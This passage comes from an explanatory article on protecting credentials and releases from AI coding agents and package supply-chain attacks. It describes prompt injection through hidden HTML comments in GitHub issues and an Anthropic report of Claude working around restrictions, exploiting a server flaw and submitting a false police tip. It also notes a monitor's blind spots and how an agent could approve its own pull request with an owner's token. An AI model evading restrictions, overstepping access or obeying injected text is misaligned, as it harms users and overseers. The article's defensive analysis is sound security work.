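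The Copilot attack also shows that a person's presence may add little protection. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the other two attacks started automatically, but someone had to assign the malicious issue to Copilot. The attacker had hidden the instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display on the page, so requiring a touch at that point would probably have made no difference.

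All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated its case critical and blocked one of the tools involved, Google added warnings to the AI agent's instructions, and GitHub classified the problem as a known limitation of the architecture. Guan argues that the underlying weakness remains because these AI agents process text from strangers in the same environment that holds their tools and secrets. SecurityWeek reports that Guan did not attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's fix, so the evidence that it would fail is incomplete, although blocking one tool does not remove the secrets from the environment.

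### A false police tip, with no attacker

AI agents can also cause trouble when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups such actions by Claude into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
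- using link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact from the cases it has found.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one incident in more detail. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them 81 days later. They found it marked as spam, and it had never reached investigators.

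A check on credentials would not have prevented this, because a public tip form presumably needs no login and so would not have triggered a security key prompt. A person who had to approve the submission itself would have been much more likely to stop it, because the form concerned a real murder that Claude knew nothing about.

The report also gives reason to doubt that a blocked prompt merely stops the work. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. An AI agent that gets no answer to a fingerprint prompt might likewise look for another credential. A touch requirement therefore gives little protection if a token for the same service is in a file the agent can read.

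Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. According to Fortune, the company is also changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic had already built in response to earlier problems. It detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike a presence check, it works even when nobody is there to respond, because the action stays blocked. But it detects only particular kinds of behaviour, and it would probably have missed the police form because Claude was supposed to be using websites.

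### Copyable credentials and absent people

The table separates the losses by what would have prevented them. "Hardware key" means one that signs without a touch.

| Loss | Hardware key | Touch for each use | One-hour expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx: SSH keys copied from disk | Prevents it | Adds protection against malware still on the machine | Limits use of the copy |
| Nx: tokens copied from disk | No effect on tokens | Helps only if it guards the token | Limits use of the copy |
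| Nx: private repositories made public a day later | No effect on tokens | Helps only if it guards the token | Prevents most of it |
| Shai-Hulud: packages published from a victim's machine | Doesn't prevent it | Prevents most of it | Helps if no token is valid at the time |
| Comment and Control: secrets leaked from CI | Unavailable on a hosted runner | Stops the job as well | Helps if the attacker is slow |
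| False police tip | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Most of the damage in the Nx theft, and the leak in Comment and Control, came from credentials that could be copied. Developers at their desks would have lost the same tokens, because their approval wasn't required. The absence of a person matters more when malware or an AI agent acts from a machine that already has access, as when a worm publishes from its victim's computer. The false tip is another example, although the missing check was on the form rather than on a credential.

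A developer who wants to stop requiring a physical touch for credential use should first remove any tokens that can be copied. An attacker would then have to act through the developer's machine or sandbox while in control of it. The attacker could still have enough time to publish a package or install a new key, so actions with lasting effects need a human check even when routine credential use does not.

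## Moving the human check to release or merge

A release gate is a human check on a finished result, before anyone publishes, merges or deploys it. An AI agent can run all night without triggering a prompt, but its work doesn't reach users until a person approves it, perhaps hours later.

npm has had such a gate since 22 May 2026, under the name staged publishing. It splits publishing into an upload, which a program can do alone, and an approval, which requires two-factor authentication (2FA): a security key, passkey or one-time code on top of the usual login. *two factor authentication across package registries* (2026), a survey of how registries check publishers' identities, puts the underlying problem simply: "A CI job cannot tap a security key." The usual way around this was to give the job a long-lived token that skipped 2FA.

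### From the CI job to the registry

Suppose an AI agent finishes version 2.4.0 of a library at 2 a.m. and a CI job builds it. With staged publishing, the release then goes like this:

1. The job runs `npm stage publish`, which uploads the package to a queue. npm doesn't ask for 2FA, and nobody can install the version yet.
2. npm scans the package for malware and emails the maintainer.
3. In the morning, the maintainer finds the version with `npm stage list`, reads its details with `npm stage view <stage-id>` and fetches the file with `npm stage download <stage-id>`.
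4. The maintainer runs `npm stage approve <stage-id>` to publish the version or `npm stage reject <stage-id>` to remove it. Both commands require 2FA.

The maintainer can also do the review on npm's website, so a phone is enough. The Approve button stays disabled until the malware scan finishes, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). (GitHub owns npm.)

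*Staged publishing for supply-chain security* (Best, 2026) describes testing the queue before using it for nuqs, a library with over three million downloads a week. Staged versions don't expire, and Best has left one in the queue for a month. Nobody can stage the same version number again unless a maintainer first rejects the staged version.

Six of the 40 overnight calls in the earlier example had to wait until morning. With staging, the 2 a.m. release becomes an upload that succeeds at once, so only five calls wait: the change to the production server and the four CI jobs that install the new release. If those jobs tested the package file directly from the build, only the production change would wait.

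The approval applies to one stored file. It also covers the tag that determines who gets the version by default, because npm doesn't let anyone change a staged version's tag. This is close to an operation-bound approval, but the maintainer has to trust npm to enforce the link between the approval and the file, since npm doesn't describe the authenticator's signature as covering the file.

The 2FA check doesn't always prove that a person is present. A security key needs a touch, but `npm stage approve` also accepts a one-time code through its `--otp` option. A program that can read the secret used to generate those codes, perhaps from a password manager open on the laptop, can produce one with nobody there. Maintainers who want proof of a physical act should use a security key. They should also approve from a device that the AI agent can't control. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time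 controls for npm* similarly advises approving from a trusted device.

### Closing the direct route

Staged publishing adds a safe route without removing the unsafe ones. An attacker who finds a token that still allows `npm publish` will use that instead.

The main setting is in trusted publishing, npm's version of identity federation. It lets the maintainer choose what each trusted CI workflow may do with its short-lived npm credential. Staging is always allowed, and direct publishing and moving tags are separate options. A workflow with both options turned off can only stage versions. If it tries to approve one, npm rejects the attempt because approval requires proof of presence.

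Configurations created before 20 May 2026 can undo this because they allow direct publishing by default, so older projects have to change theirs. A package can also have up to ten configurations, and GitHub accepts a request that matches any of them. A strict configuration therefore doesn't prevent direct publishing through a forgotten permissive one. npm also recommends the package setting "Require two-factor authentication and disallow tokens", which stops ordinary tokens from publishing.

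Trusted publishing doesn't yet work on a team's own CI machines. For these, GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) introduced a token that can stage versions but can't publish them. It is still a bearer credential, and it can do more than its name suggests:

| Credential in the CI job | Stage a version | Publish directly | Move tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing, stage-only | Yes | No | No, unless a maintainer turns it on |
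| Trusted publishing with direct publishing on | Yes | Yes | No, unless a maintainer turns it on |
| Stage-only token | Yes | No | Yes |
| Token that bypasses 2FA | Yes | Yes, if the package allows tokens | Yes |

### What a thief can do with a stage-only credential

A thief can put malware in the queue and hope that the maintainer approves it. They can also delay a real release by taking its version number. If the thief stages 2.4.1, the maintainer must reject that version before releasing the real 2.4.1.

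Tags are a more serious risk. Most people install whatever version the `latest` tag points to. A thief with a stage-only token can't add malware to the registry, but could point `latest` at an old version with a known security flaw, or at a test release that the maintainer approved for a few users. They could also mark good versions as deprecated, which might push people towards a worse one. None of this requires approval. In September, GitHub extended tag management to trusted publishing but left it off by default (*Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing*, 2026). A project that can move its tags by hand should keep this permission off.

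The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) describes a flaw, which Bloom Security reported in June, that could let an attacker publish without stealing anything. As with the federation rules for AWS, the attacker could take over an abandoned repository name, because npm ignored a repository's permanent ID until that repository had published its first version. A new configuration now expires after 48 hours unless somebody publishes with it, and the first publication ties it to the repository's ID. A stage-only configuration would have restricted such an attacker to the queue. But a maintainer who creates one should probably approve a first version within 48 hours, in case staging alone doesn't count as publishing.

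npm now also refuses identity tokens from jobs that a comment on a GitHub issue has triggered. This closes one way for a stranger's text to start a release.

### The end of tokens that skip 2FA

npm is gradually retiring the tokens that let CI jobs publish without 2FA. In May 2026 it cancelled all existing tokens that had write access and skipped 2FA, after attackers published 639 infected versions of 323 packages in about an hour, according to VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. That was only a reset, since maintainers could create new ones.

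The permanent change came in GitHub's July plan, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, which has two steps. The first, which took effect at the end of that month, restricts granular access tokens that bypass 2FA. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) explains that a leaked token of this kind had been enough to create more tokens or add a maintainer. Both actions now require a person to complete a 2FA challenge. So does changing the trusted publishing settings, which prevents a thief from using such a token to turn a stage-only workflow into one that publishes directly.

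The second step will stop these tokens from publishing directly, but they will still be able to read private packages and stage new versions. GitHub's target is around January 2027, which it repeated on 18 September, but it hasn't named a day. Until then, a token that skips 2FA can bypass the queue on any package that still accepts tokens.

The change won't make staging compulsory. A maintainer can move from a token to trusted publishing with direct publishing turned on, and then no person will check the release.

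### Adoption

npm doesn't publish adoption figures for staged publishing and doesn't show which packages use it. Commit's *OIDC Provenance Didn’t Save TanStack or Red Hat* found early users by searching packages' CI configuration files in June. They included nanoid, with 208 million downloads a week, and preact, with 23 million. Commit sells package monitoring, and a handful of names says little about npm's 5.7 million packages.

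Many large projects had not yet adopted trusted publishing, the step before this one. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* bases its title claim on a check of the 27 most downloaded packages.

InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available, Adding a Human Approval Step* includes reactions from the security researcher Adnan Khan, who urged everyone to turn the feature on immediately, and a Hacker News commenter, who doubted that enough maintainers would. The tools pnpm, Yarn and release-it have quickly added support. Packagist, the registry for PHP packages, plans a release step that a maintainer confirms with a FIDO authenticator, and Python developers are discussing staged releases for PyPI.

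### Required reviewers on a deployment

In GitHub Actions, a team can add required reviewers to a deployment environment such as `prod`. When a job refers to that environment, GitHub pauses it before its first step and notifies the reviewers. Once one of them approves, the job starts and can use the environment's secrets. The request can wait for up to 30 days, so a developer can review an overnight deployment in the morning.

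GitHub normally accepts this approval from a browser that is already signed in, without a new touch or fingerprint. It also accepts approvals through its API, so a program that holds a reviewer's access token may be able to approve a deployment with nobody present. This weakness matters on a laptop where an AI agent can read the developer's tokens.

The timing also differs from npm's queue. A deployment reviewer decides before the job runs, so they can look at the source code and earlier test results but not at anything the job will build. This matters because attackers can publish malware through a project's own pipeline, as two attacks in 2026 showed. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in six minutes. According to Best, they had poisoned the cache, a store of files that GitHub Actions reuses between jobs,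 so that their malware got into a legitimate publishing run. A reviewer approving that run would have seen nothing wrong. On 1 June, an attacker who had taken over a GitHub account at Red Hat used the company's CI pipeline to publish 32 infected packages.

In both cases the packages carried valid provenance, a signed record of the pipeline that built them. The record was accurate because the projects' real pipelines had built the malware. Commit argues that staged publishing would have held all these versions back, which is right if the projects had also blocked direct publishing. The attack could then not have succeeded in six minutes unless a maintainer was awake and carelessly approved the releases.

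A team can use both gates. npm lets a maintainer name a GitHub environment in the trusted publishing configuration, so only a job from that environment can stage a version. One person then approves the start of the job, and another can approve the version it stages.

### Reviewing an AI agent's branch

For most code, the human check before release is the review of a pull request. The AI agent pushes to its own branch and asks to merge it into the main branch. GitHub shows the changes line by line, and branch protection can block the merge until somebody approves it. If merging starts a deployment automatically, approving the merge is the last human decision before the code goes live.

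A pull-request approval, like a deployment approval, normally needs only a signed-in session, and a program with the right token can give it. GitHub prevents people from approving their own pull requests, but it identifies them by account. If the AI agent opens a pull request under a bot account and then finds its owner's token on the laptop, it could approve its own work as the owner. If it works under the owner's account, the owner can't give the required approval, so a colleague has to. It is best to give the AI agent a separate account and keep the owner's tokens out of its reach.

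The branch can also change after the review. A developer might approve it at 8 a.m., and the AI agent might push another commit at 8:05 after a test fails. GitHub can cancel earlier approvals when new commits arrive, but a team has to turn this on. Otherwise, the approval also covers the new commit, which nobody has read. Santos-Grueiro's advisories describe a similar problem, in which approvals no longer matched the action.

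Some package registries depend entirely on this gate. Homebrew, nixpkgs and conda-forge keep their package definitions in a Git repository and accept new versions as pull requests. They have no publisher accounts of their own, so any second factor belongs to the reviewer's GitHub account. GitHub requires 2FA only for groups of users it selects, but its criteria cover people who contribute code.

| Gate | When the person decides | What the approval requires |
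|---|---|---|
| npm staged publishing | After the build, before anyone can install the package | A fresh 2FA challenge, with a security key or a one-time code |
| Deployment reviewers | Before the deployment job starts | Normally a signed-in session |
| Pull-request review | Before the merge, and often before the final build | Normally a signed-in session |

Best's release process for nuqs requires human checks on both npm and GitHub. A maintainer starts a job that stages the package and drafts a release page on GitHub. The maintainer then approves the package on npm with 2FA and publishes the release page by hand. Publishing the page starts another job, which stops if the package isn't live on npm, so someone who takes over only the GitHub account can't complete the release.

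### Harm done before the gate

A release gate controls only the finished work. If an AI agent reads a customer database at 1 a.m. and follows a malicious instruction to send it to a stranger, the data is gone before anybody reviews the branch. The attacker may not want the work to pass review. In the Comment and Control demonstrations, the secrets leaked without anybody merging anything.

The build can leak secrets too. A CI job usually installs other people's packages before it stages its own, and an infected package may run a script during installation. Since version 12, npm runs these scripts only if the project allows them, but malware can still run when the job tests the code.

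A reviewer who downloads the AI agent's branch and runs its tests on a laptop gives that code access to whatever is on the laptop, which may be more than the AI agent had in its sandbox. Running the tests in another sandbox is safer.

Other actions, such as deleting a live database, sending an email or submitting a form to the police, take effect immediately, so there is no finished result to hold for review. A team can sometimes add a stage at which a person can catch a mistake. The AI agent could write the deletion script for a person to run, or work on a copy of the database. The service could also keep deleted data for 30 days. Where none of this is possible, the check has to stay on the action itself, and the AI agent must not hold a credential that lets it skip the check.

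### Whether the reviewer notices

Staging gives maintainers time and a file to inspect, but they still have to notice what is wrong with it. Best checks for tampering by comparing hashes instead of reading the package. npm provides a SHA-512 hash of the staged file, and Best rebuilds the package from source on another machine, in a container that matches GitHub's. If the rebuilt package has the same hash, nobody changed the package between the source code and the queue. Best designed this for the case where GitHub itself is compromised.

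The check would very probably have exposed the TanStack malware, because a rebuild without the poisoned cache would have produced a different file. It would have exposed the Red Hat attack only if the maintainer had rebuilt from the main branch, because the attacker had added commits outside the normal branches and a rebuild from those would have matched. It doesn't help if a misled AI agent has written a backdoor into the main branch, since both builds would contain it. Many projects can't use the method yet because their builds don't produce identical files each time.

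That leaves reading the changes, and Hossain and colleagues' participants often missed a problem even when they saw the exact details of a single action. A night's work by an AI agent is much longer than one action, though the reviewer has more time and can run tests. Small pull requests help, as does a record of what the AI agent read before it made each change. If the record shows that the AI agent opened a stranger's bug report, the reviewer can first check the changes made after that.

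npm's website may make careless approval easier. It is introducing batches, in which one 2FA challenge approves up to 100 packages. This suits projects that release dozens of related packages together, but a maintainer could easily miss one bad package among them.

The email about each staged version is a better defence when nobody expects a release. Best would immediately block a request that they hadn't started. The email helps less if the attacker waits for a real release and infects that one, as happened at TanStack, because the maintainer expects the email.

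Even an imperfect human check slows a worm such as Shai-Hulud, because the worm can't spread through maintainers who reject the infected version. Users can also delay installing very new releases, as pnpm does. This gives other people time to find malware that the maintainer missed, but it also delays urgent security fixes.
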